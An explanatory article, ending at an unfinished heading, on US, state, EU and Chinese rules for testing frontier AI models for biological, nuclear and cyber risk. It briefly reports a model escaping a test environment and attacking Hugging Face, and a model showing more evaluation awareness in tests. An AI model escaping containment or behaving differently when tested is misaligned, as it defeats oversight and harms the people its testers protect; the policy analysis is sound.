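# Self-certification and mandatory testing of AI systems that pose biological, nuclear or national security risks

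## What self-certification and mandatory testing mean

Under self-certification, an AI developer tests its own model and declares it safe or compliant without needing an outside body to agree first. Under mandatory testing, the law requires tests, and someone other than the developer runs or controls them. The United States mostly relies on self-certification, even for models that may be able to help someone make a biological weapon or attack critical computer systems.

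OpenAI released one such model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the AI blogger Zvi quotes the company's assessment, which rated the model "High" for biological and chemical capability and "Critical", a more severe level, for cybersecurity. OpenAI had written those levels, judged the model against them, and decided to release it with what it called its strongest safeguards yet, and no federal law required anyone else to agree.

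Many lawmakers want a public authority, or at least an independent tester, to help assess AI systems. At a hearing in July 2026, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, took up a witness's call for a regulatory regime, "not self-certification", according to the committee's *Cantwell Says It’s Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*. Some Republicans are interested too. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) describes talks between Majority Leader John Thune and senators of both parties about sending government auditors to test companies' products. President Trump has preferred "self-policing", a phrase quoted in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), and the accord he signed with the leading companies in September is voluntary.

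### The basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. That definition is too vague for a statute, so American drafts usually count the computation used in training. A House bill sets the threshold at more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including those used for any later substantial modification, according to Rep. Trahan's office (2026). The think tank CSIS explains in *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules, that the European Union uses a lower threshold and can also designate smaller models that pose a systemic risk. Some texts also consider the developer's revenue. The Future of Privacy Forum points out in *Frontier AI Goes Federal* that one federal draft covers only developers with more than $50 million in gross revenue, whereas the state laws it examined use revenue only to identify large developers. A laboratory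 with a very capable model and little revenue could therefore fall outside the federal draft but still come under state law.

Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of an AI model to cause mass casualties or comparable damage. CSIS found that current US bills set the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 50 to 100 deaths, or more than $1 billion in damage. State laws also require the harm to come from a single incident. The federal draft that FPF examined omits this condition, so a string of smaller attacks might count as a catastrophe under the draft but not under the state laws. Most of the bills also cover loss of control, in which a model acts against its operators' wishes, even if nobody intends harm. Loss of control requires different tests from misuse.

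Uplift is how much more a person can do towards a harmful goal with a model than with the other tools available. A model that recites a passage from a microbiology textbook may look alarming but give no uplift, because the reader could have opened the textbook. A model that works out why someone's experiment keeps failing may give a lot. Uplift also depends on the person, because experts and beginners get stuck in different places. This makes uplift hard to measure, and somebody has to decide what to do when the measurements are inconclusive. OpenAI made that decision itself when it launched an earlier product, ChatGPT agent. It took the cautious option and treated the launch as High in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence of meaningful help.

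A capability evaluation is a structured test of whether a model can do, or help someone do, a specified dangerous task. Testers rarely set the dangerous task itself, and instead use a harmless one that requires similar skills. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, collects several examples from OpenAI's published account of its tests. In one, the model had to predict which hypotheses an experiment would support, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. In another, an outside firm had the model modify the DNA of three benign organisms in a simulated laboratory. How useful such a score is for judging weapons risk depends on how well the substitute task was chosen. It also depends on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be under test, which can make its behaviour in the test unrepresentative. OpenAI reported more signs of evaluation awareness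 in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor.

A safeguard is a measure that stops people from using a model's dangerous abilities. Developers filter inputs and outputs, check who holds an account, and train models to refuse certain requests. A tester has to examine these measures separately from the abilities they cover, and SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how. SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, tested several versions of the same underlying model. It used a version without biological safeguards to find out what the model could do, and a version with only the outer filters switched off to find out whether the model itself would refuse. An early version of the second kind rarely refused requests for help with evading screening, but OpenAI then supplied an update that refused every such request. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout.

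A company may still be allowed to release a model found to have dangerous capabilities if someone judges that its safeguards are good enough. That judgement is much harder to defend for an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter, because users can remove the refusals and run the model without the filters.

### Biological, nuclear and national security risk

Biological risk is the chance that a model helps someone obtain, make or spread a pathogen or toxin. At the July hearing, Cantwell was particularly worried about new pathogens that are hard to detect and counter. Legislation usually groups this risk with chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons under the abbreviation CBRN.

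Nuclear risk, in this debate, means help with designing or building a nuclear weapon. It does not include reactor safety, though reactor licensing is cited as a precedent for licensing AI. A would-be bomb maker needs enriched uranium or plutonium as well as knowledge. Governments classify much of the design knowledge, so a private tester without clearance cannot easily tell whether a model's answer is dangerous or only sounds dangerous.

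"National security" is the loosest of the three labels. It covers biological and nuclear weapons, and usually cyberattacks too, because their targets include systems that a whole country depends on. The witness at Cantwell's hearing, Asad Ramzanali of Vanderbilt University, named banks, hospitals and telecommunications. A model meets OpenAI's threshold for Critical cyber capability if, for instance, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems with no human help. According to CSIS, cyber risk also led the White House to briefly consider pre-release government review, after Anthropic's Mythos model reportedly found thousands of vulnerabilities across major operating systems in April 2026.

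Four public bodies come up repeatedly:

- **CAISI**, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the unit of the US Commerce Department that evaluates AI models; until a change of name it was the US AI Safety Institute.
- **The National Security Agency (NSA)** is the Defense Department agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks.
- **The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA)** is the part of the US Energy Department that maintains the nuclear stockpile and oversees the weapons laboratories.
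- **The UK AI Security Institute**, formerly the AI Safety Institute, is the British government's body for testing advanced models, and appears among the outside evaluators in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

### From self-certification to pre-release approval

Several arrangements lie between letting a company answer only to itself and making it wait for a licence. They can be distinguished by who writes the standard, who runs the test, and who decides on release.

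| Arrangement | Who writes the standard | Who runs the test | Who decides on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certification | The developer or the government | The developer | The developer |
| Delegated certification | The government | The manufacturer's staff, acting for the government | The same staff, under powers the government can withdraw |
| Third-party audit | The developer or the government | An outside organisation | The developer, unless the law makes the audit binding |
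| Government testing without a veto | The government, for its own tests | The government | The developer |
| Pre-release approval | The government | Varies | The government |

Mandatory testing does not have its own row because a legislature can require a test and still leave the release decision with the company. People who call for "mandatory testing" do not always say whether they also want a veto over release.

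Delegated certification comes from aviation. Since 20 July 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has let Boeing issue the final airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, according to the travel blog View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX* (2026). Boeing employs the people who sign the certificates, but they legally represent the FAA, which sets the standards and audits their work. The FAA had taken this task away from Boeing in 2019 for the MAX and in 2022 for the 787. Before an agency could delegate the certification of AI models, it would need the power to certify them itself.

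"Third-party audit" covers a check by any organisation that is neither the developer nor the government. CSIS reports that Illinois now requires one for frontier developers, while California asks them only to disclose whether they used one. An auditor may check whether a company followed its own safety plan, or may test the model. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in favour of a House bill, insists on a test of the model and compares it to a crash test. Independent verification organisations, private bodies that a government would license to assess AI developers, would do the testing. SecureBio also tested the model in its work on GPT-6.2 Astra, which led to a repair. But SecureBio delivered its final report only four days before the release and had no power to delay the release.

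The United States has so far added roughly this: government testing without a veto. CAISI has agreements to evaluate models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a framework under which developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing a model with other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out using that framework for licensing or preclearance, as MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains. A company may well heed a worrying result from government scientists, but it does not have to.

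Under pre-release approval, a developer may not release a product until an authority has agreed. The authority need not run the tests itself. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a Senate bill of this kind, the MONITOR Act, under which independent verification organisations would do the testing. Some proposals weaken the authority's veto by including a deemed clearance, a rule that lets a developer release its model if the authority misses its deadline. If the agency is understaffed, such a rule could mean that the veto only delays release.

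A single regime may assign different testers to different risks. In Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), a Democratic committee aide said that work on biological or nuclear weapons might need national security expertise, while a third-party tester might be well placed to check whether AI agents deceive their operators or escape a test environment.

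### Whose standard the company certifies against

Critics of self-certification usually object that the company runs the test and makes the decision, but who writes the standard may matter as much. American car makers also certify their own products, but against federal safety standards, so a maker whose car falls short breaks the law. OpenAI certifies its models against its own Preparedness Framework, which it says it created as a guide for planning what it would do as dangerous capabilities emerged. If OpenAI misjudges a model under that framework, it has departed from its own policy, which it can also rewrite.

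These defects are separate, so a law could fix one and leave the other. An independent tester who uses the company's own thresholds can catch a wrong measurement, but not a threshold that is too lax. If the law sets the threshold but companies test their own models, the measurement is still made by a party with an interest in the result. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, campaign groups including Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) demanded both binding standards set by the government instead of the companies and independent audits of the models.

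Laws in California and New York fall between self-certification and mandatory testing. They require large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, but the developer still chooses most of what goes into it.

Even a standard set in law may not constrain developers if it is vague. The Senate negotiators were considering a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Reuters could not establish what would count as reasonable. A company that certified itself against such a vague standard would have almost as much freedom as one that wrote its own.

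## What AI developers must do today

As of December 2026, California's SB 53 is the only US statute written to address catastrophic risk that applies to companies releasing frontier models. Similar laws in New York and Illinois begin to apply on 1 January 2027. The federal arrangements are all voluntary, and none of these state or federal rules lets an outside body hold back a release because the model is dangerous. The European Union's rules are stricter and bind American companies that offer their models there.

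### Company frameworks and the CAISI agreements

Developers' own safety frameworks came first. In such a framework, a company sets out which dangerous capabilities it will test for, which results would worry it, and which safeguards it would then add. Examples include OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. As with GPT-6.2 Astra, the company itself judges the results and decides whether to release the model, and outside testers take part when it invites them.

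Developers also choose whether to give the government access to their unreleased models. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* dates the first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, to August 2024. CAISI has since renegotiated both to fit the Trump administration's priorities, and on 5 May 2026 it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

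*CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement from CAISI's parent agency, NIST, outlines how the testing works. CAISI tests models before release and can test them again afterwards. Developers often provide versions with safeguards weakened or removed. Specialists from across the government may take part, and some testing can take place in classified settings, which matters most for nuclear questions. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of still-unreleased models.

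Legally, the agreements give CAISI little beyond access. A developer that has not signed one has no obligations to CAISI, and Meta was not among the five companies that had signed by May. NIST expects the testing to lead to "voluntary product improvements", and nothing in its description of the testing would stop a company from releasing a model immediately after a bad result.

### The executive order of 2 June 2026

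President Trump's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), created a second route for government access. It gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. The NSA director decides whether a model scores high enough to count as a "covered frontier model".

The remaining steps are up to the developer. A company may ask the government whether a model still under development would qualify. If it would, the company may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the company and the government choose together. This release is meant to let the partners, including operators of critical infrastructure, use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before attackers have a comparable model.

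The 30 days are a maximum, so a company that offered the government a week would still comply with the order. The period ends with the release to trusted partners, which may come before the public release. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, an earlier draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry had pushed for 14.

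The order's scheme for frontier models covers only cyber capability. A model that could guide someone through making a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not count as a covered frontier model. Federal testing for biological and nuclear risk therefore still depends on the CAISI agreements.

Section 3(c), the part that opponents of licensing wanted, states that the scheme authorises no mandatory licensing or preclearance. This binds the agencies that carry out the order, so an official could not cite the order as authority to make the voluntary scheme a condition of release. Congress could still pass a licensing law, and a president could replace the executive order with a new one.

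The agencies finished the voluntary framework at about the time the order required, and the White House went through it with the companies on 4 August. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish the text, so only a select group of companies would know the details. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia attended the meeting and that smaller laboratories were unhappy about the secrecy.

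There are decent reasons to keep the benchmark secret, since developers could train their models to a published test and attackers could learn from it which skills matter most. Those reasons apply much less to the procedural rules, such as how long the government gets to test a model and what it does with a bad result. Outsiders currently cannot tell how much the participating companies have agreed to.

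### The White House Accord of 29 September 2026

Trump and the leaders of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump now prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI but is not one of the six.

The Accord asks each company for four controls, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* sets out:

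- internal controls that monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company has fixed any problems;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that also assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company acts on them.

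The companies also promised to meet regularly to develop common standards.

The Accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", but as National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* explains, it imposes no penalties, puts no federal agency in charge of compliance and sets up no government certification. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a decision to stick with self-regulation.

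The external audit is the most substantial of the four promises, since a company that keeps it will no longer be the only judge of its own controls. The National Law Review compares it to the outside checks that banks and listed companies already undergo. Under the Accord, however, the auditor checks whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. An auditor could therefore truthfully report that a weak filter works as designed. Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the text names no common auditor or single testing method, so two companies could both keep the promise with audits of very different depth. The auditor reports to the board, and the four commitments do not require an audit before any particular release.

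The Accord also covers weapons risks unevenly. It gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as examples of what companies should monitor, but not nuclear weapons, although the wording allows for other areas.

The accord's signatories acknowledged that it could later make sense to write its four steps into law, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). A lawmaker could cite that statement to argue that the companies have already accepted a binding audit in principle. But if Congress codified the four steps unchanged, the law would require a third-party audit and still let the company decide on release.

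### State laws

**California's SB 53** took effect on 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. Any company that trains such a model is a frontier developer. If the company and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer and has many more duties.

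A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework covering ten topics, including how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, uses outside assessors, and protects unreleased model weights from theft. Before or when it releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and disclose how much third-party evaluators were involved. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months.

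Some duties apply to smaller frontier developers as well. They must publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although the law excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith.

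California's SB 53 made the companies' published frameworks legally enforceable. The major developers had already adopted them voluntarily, according to the legislature's findings, but a large developer that breaks its own framework now faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state attorney general can seek the penalty.

But the law sets no minimum for what a developer must write under each topic, so a company with a very lax threshold for biological risk would probably comply as long as it published the threshold and kept to it. The company may also change the threshold, and then has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. So it could loosen a threshold, release a model under the looser one and explain the change afterwards.

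The penalties are small for companies of this size. One million dollars is at most 0.2% of a large frontier developer's annual revenue, and a much smaller share for the leading laboratories. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller one that failed to report an incident would face no fine under it.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also matters for anyone drafting a federal bill. The harm must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The definition covers expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, but it covers a cyberattack only if the model acts with no meaningful human oversight. If a criminal group shut down a power grid by directing a model step by step, the attack would seem to fall outside the definition, even though the June executive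 order is about this kind of misuse.

California's law does not apply where federal law preempts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between the developer and a federal body. The state may also let developers satisfy its incident-reporting rules by following an equivalent federal rule.

**New York's RAISE Act**, the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 aligned it with the Californian law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the two states now require the same frameworks and release reports and use the same definition of catastrophic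 risk. The heaviest duties again fall on large developers, for which BillTrack50's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives the same $500 million revenue threshold.

New York is stricter than California on some points. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can write further rules, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Large developers must file a disclosure statement every two years and pay a share of the office's costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. An early version of the bill would have made them hire third-party auditors, but legislators dropped that requirement.

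The disclosure statement is the closest American state law comes to a condition that developers must meet before releasing a model. According to *New York S 8828*, a summary by the bill tracker PolicyRisk, a large developer may not develop, deploy or run a frontier model in New York unless it has a current statement and has paid a fee. But the statement contains business names, addresses, owners and contacts, so a company could meet the requirement and still release a model that had failed every safety test. The rule may still be a useful precedent, because it shows a state requiring developers to do something before they can lawfully deploy a model.

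California and New York both acknowledge that they rely on AI developers. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats a statement of intent from California's SB 53, that collective safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

Governor JB Pritzker signed **Illinois's SB 315**, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Its definitions and thresholds closely follow those of California and New York, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) shows, but it also requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance.

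Most of the law applies from 1 January 2027, and the framework and audit duties apply from 1 January 2028, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). Developers must report critical safety incidents to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). Only the attorney general can enforce the law. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

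Illinois will thus be the first state to require outside audits of AI developers, though these audits will cover less than the word may suggest. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law, which largely means whether it has followed the framework it wrote for itself. Because the audit is annual, a company could release a model in February and no auditor would review how it handled that release until the following winter.

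**California's September 2026 laws on auditors** regulate auditors without requiring audits. Governor Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how an auditor can qualify as an independent verification organisation. The agency must consider applicants' technical expertise and their independence from the companies they assess. A developer may pay such an organisation at market rates, but the payment must not depend on the result.

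California's law on assessing AI safety risks does not require developers to hire an outside assessor. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the scheme a "voluntary flexible framework". Amendments on 24 August weakened it by removing a proposed state commission on AI standards and provisions telling the state to develop minimum compliance standards. The software industry group BSA welcomed these changes in a letter to legislators.

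The main incentive left in the law is that an audit to a standard identified under SB 813 is relevant, though not conclusive, evidence if someone sues a company over harm from its AI system. A developer worried about liability might pay for an audit for that reason alone. It is hard to guess whether many will, since an unfavourable audit would presumably be relevant too.

A companion law, AB 1405, applies to anyone who sells audits needed to comply with California law. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes a public registry that the state must open by 1 January 2029, after which unregistered auditors may not offer or conduct such audits. Auditors may not take a job with the company they are auditing during the audit. Earlier versions would have extended that ban to 12 months after the audit, which would have better deterred auditors from going easy on a future employer. Illinois's audit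 requirement starts a year before California's registry has to open, so the first mandatory audits may come from a profession that hardly any public body has vetted.

### The European Union and China

The EU AI Act regulates general-purpose models directly and has a special category for those with systemic risk. It presumes that a model belongs in that category if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that the model will meet it, so a company may have to notify while it is still training the model.

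The provider does the routine testing. Under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, it must evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 offers one way to show compliance. Signatories must consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as well as cyberattacks. They must also send a report on each model to the AI Office, the European Commission's unit for these models, by the time the model goes on the EU market. Signatories also promise to use independent external evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator can be found. Meta declined to sign when the Code came out, so it must show in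 some other way that it complies with the Act.

The AI Office has stronger powers than any American body. It can demand documents, and under Article 92 it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can do this when the provider's information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, especially after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The provider must then give access to the model, which can include its source code. Under Article 93 the Commission can ask the provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

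The duties on providers have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing parts of the Act, mainly those covering high-risk AI systems, which are a separate category. It did not propose changing the enforcement date for general-purpose models.

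Under the EU AI Act, a provider that has completed its own evaluation and paperwork may release a model without approval from the AI Office. The Commission's strongest powers, such as ordering a recall, are most useful when the model runs on the company's servers, because a recall can then end access. Recalling an open-weight model would not remove copies that people had already downloaded.

China requires something close to approval before release. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, the company waits for the regulator to accept the filing before it launches the service. The company or a contractor tests the model against a long list of questions, and officials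 also question it themselves. But the tests deal mostly with political content, discrimination and infringements of people's rights, and are poorly suited to finding out whether a model could help with a biological weapon. The measures also exempt any model, however powerful, that a company develops or uses without offering it to the public in China.

### The rules compared

| Rule | Voluntary or binding? | Who tests? | Who can stop the release? |
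|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety frameworks | Voluntary in origin; California can now fine large developers that break theirs | The developer | The developer |
| CAISI agreements | Voluntary | CAISI, with other federal agencies | The developer |
| Executive order of 2 June 2026 | Voluntary | Federal agencies, for cyber capability only | The developer |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | The developer, with an external auditor checking its controls | The developer |
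| California SB 53 | Binding since 1 January 2026 | The developer | The developer |
| New York RAISE Act | Binding from 1 January 2027 | The developer | The developer, once it has filed its disclosure and paid its fee |
| Illinois SB 315 | Binding from 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | The developer, with a yearly outside audit of compliance | The developer |
| California SB 813 | Voluntary for developers | An independent verification organisation, if the developer hires one | The developer |
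| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Binding; enforceable since 2 August 2026 | The provider; the AI Office can run its own evaluation | The provider at launch; the Commission can restrict or recall the model |
| China's filing requirement | Binding for services offered to the public | The provider or its contractor, with checks by officials | The Cyberspace Administration of China |

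## Why lawmakers say self-certification is not enough

Lawmakers who want stricter American rules often compare AI with older dangerous technologies. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cantwell Q&A* (2026), from a hearing on 30 July 2026, Ramzanali tells Senator Cantwell that the scale of the problem is "not commensurate with a self-certification voluntary regime" and that no other field answers massive safety and security concerns with paperwork. Cantwell replies that self-certification "certainly hasn't worked out in aviation". She led the 2020 law on aircraft certification that followed two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, according to Capitol Releases. But her comparison is inexact, because aviation's problem was delegated certification, with Boeing employees certifying on the FAA's behalf. ArcaMax mentions accusations that these employees came under "undue pressure".

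A week before the hearing, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. More incidents and warnings followed over the summer. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations, including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, sent their letter to Senate leaders. They asked for binding standards, independent audits and more examination of models before companies deploy them, even internally. They also asked Congress to let states go further than federal law.

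President Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson supported self-regulation instead. "They're going to police themselves," Trump said after signing the Accord, according to The Korea Times' *Trump touts AI boss pledge to self-regulate* (2026). Johnson had used almost the same words two weeks earlier. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) also quotes Trump's claim that the government already has "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. However, the government can use much of that power only after harm has occurred.

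The critics make five separate arguments, and the defenders have better replies to some than to others.

### Conflict of interest

Under self-certification, the company that earns money from a release also judges whether it is safe. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, told a technology summit in October that there was "just too much profit motive" for voluntary safeguards to work, MeriTalk reports. The organisations behind the September letter wrote that AI companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety".

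The concern that companies will interpret test results in their own favor seems more plausible than the accusation that they will lie about them. Tests for biological uplift often give unclear results, and people with a launch date to meet may interpret those results in their company's favor without noticing. OpenAI's cautious choice over ChatGPT agent shows that companies can resist this temptation, but a regime that depends on them resisting it every time is fragile.

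The best reply to these lawmakers is that companies have their own reasons to be careful, since a careless company could lose customers, its reputation and lawsuits. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said the Accord was meant to assure customers that AI "works in the way that we intend". The day before the signing, OpenAI held back a model, Astra 6.1, because it had failed the company's own safety tests (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026).

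These incentives work best for faults that customers notice. If a model deletes a client's files, the client complains and may switch to a rival. But if a model would help one user in ten million to culture a pathogen, the other users are still satisfied with it, so the company sees no complaints or lost sales that would warn it before the first disaster.

Trump has offered another defence, perhaps unintentionally. In a post on 14 September, quoted in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), he dismissed executives' warnings by asking when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. The question is also difficult for critics, because executives who cared only about profit would be unlikely to ask for such rules. One possible answer is that large companies can gain from rules that smaller rivals cannot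 afford to follow. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, welcomed the companies' calls for regulation but warned against rules that lock in monopolies. Evan Greer of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, quoted by Common Dreams, wanted Congress to listen to independent experts instead of the executives. An executive's support for regulation in general is therefore weak evidence of how fairly the company would judge its own model.

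Even Elon Musk, one of the Accord's signatories, sees a weakness in self-certification. He said that the companies had in effect agreed to "grading each other's homework", which he called much better than each grading its own, "for obvious reasons". But none of the Accord's four commitments has companies testing each other's models. Rivals have the expertise to find each other's mistakes, but they also have reasons to go easy on a company that will grade them next, and few would want to give a competitor an unreleased model.

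### Promises without penalties

Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, objected to the Accord the day after the signing. He said at a hearing that companies that were only "morally bound" could choose to stop being bound. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Senator Andy Kim of New Jersey also thought voluntary measures were too weak to protect critical infrastructure.

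A company that abandoned a promise its chief executive had made at the White House would at least be embarrassed. Trump also said that he would appoint someone to oversee the Accord and that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. AP adds that the companies were already taking some of the promised steps or had committed to them. Those promises are therefore easy to keep, but the Accord contained little that was new.

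Senator Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, wants the industry to work out first how to regulate itself and what should happen to companies that break the rules. He says Congress could then write some of those rules into law. This would keep Congress from locking bad standards into law. California has already done something similar by making large developers' own safety frameworks enforceable. Blumenthal's objection therefore applies only partly to those frameworks, though it applies fully to the Accord and the CAISI agreements. The weakness of Tillis's plan is that companies would draft the rules themselves, and nothing would require them to finish.

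Blumenthal's argument can apply even to companies that act in good faith. A company may sincerely sign a commitment and then drop it years later, after a change of owner or when it is running out of money. Some companies never sign. Partly for this reason, Schiff wants legislation that would place independent monitors inside every AI company, not only those that volunteer.

### Competition

The remaining three arguments would hold even if every company were honest and kept its word.

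Schiff calls the first "a collective action problem", meaning that each company does what makes sense for itself and all of them end up worse off. A company that spends longer on safety risks falling behind one that does not. Johnson answered that companies don't need the government to tell them to slow down: "If they want to slow it down, they should." But a company that wants everyone to slow down may have good reason not to slow down alone.

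The heads of leading AI laboratories have come close to agreeing with Schiff. On 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower development, and WLRN reports that Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with him. Amodei said Anthropic could carry out one part of his plan alone, by giving outside evaluators desks, badges and laptops in its offices. The other parts needed coordination across the industry and between governments, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*.

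Whether such companies need a law depends on what each would do if it could trust the others. Suppose two companies each have a model almost ready and could spend two more months testing it. If each would wait as long as the other does, a voluntary pact may be enough, provided each can check that the other is keeping it. If each would rather release early whatever the other does, because the first to launch wins the customers, a pact without penalties will probably collapse, even though each would prefer both waiting to both releasing early. The statements of September 2026 suggest the first situation, while Schiff describes the second. It is hard to tell from public statements which is right, because a company in either situation could sincerely call for everyone to slow down, but a law that binds both companies would work in either case.

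Johnson's stronger reply is about China. An American law would bind American companies, so the United States could fall behind China by being careful, just as a careful company could fall behind its competitors. Schiff himself says the problem confronts the industry globally. A federal law could cover foreign models sold in the United States, but it could not stop a laboratory in China from developing them. At the July hearing, Cantwell suggested learning from the treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, though Ramzanali called the international side "the hardest".

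Still, Johnson was arguing against a moratorium on AI development, which would reduce the American lead far more than a test lasting a month or two. Rep. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat who has proposed reviews of about that length, says his plan "isn't about stopping AI". The China argument is stronger against long or open-ended reviews than against testing itself.

### Harm beyond what a company can pay

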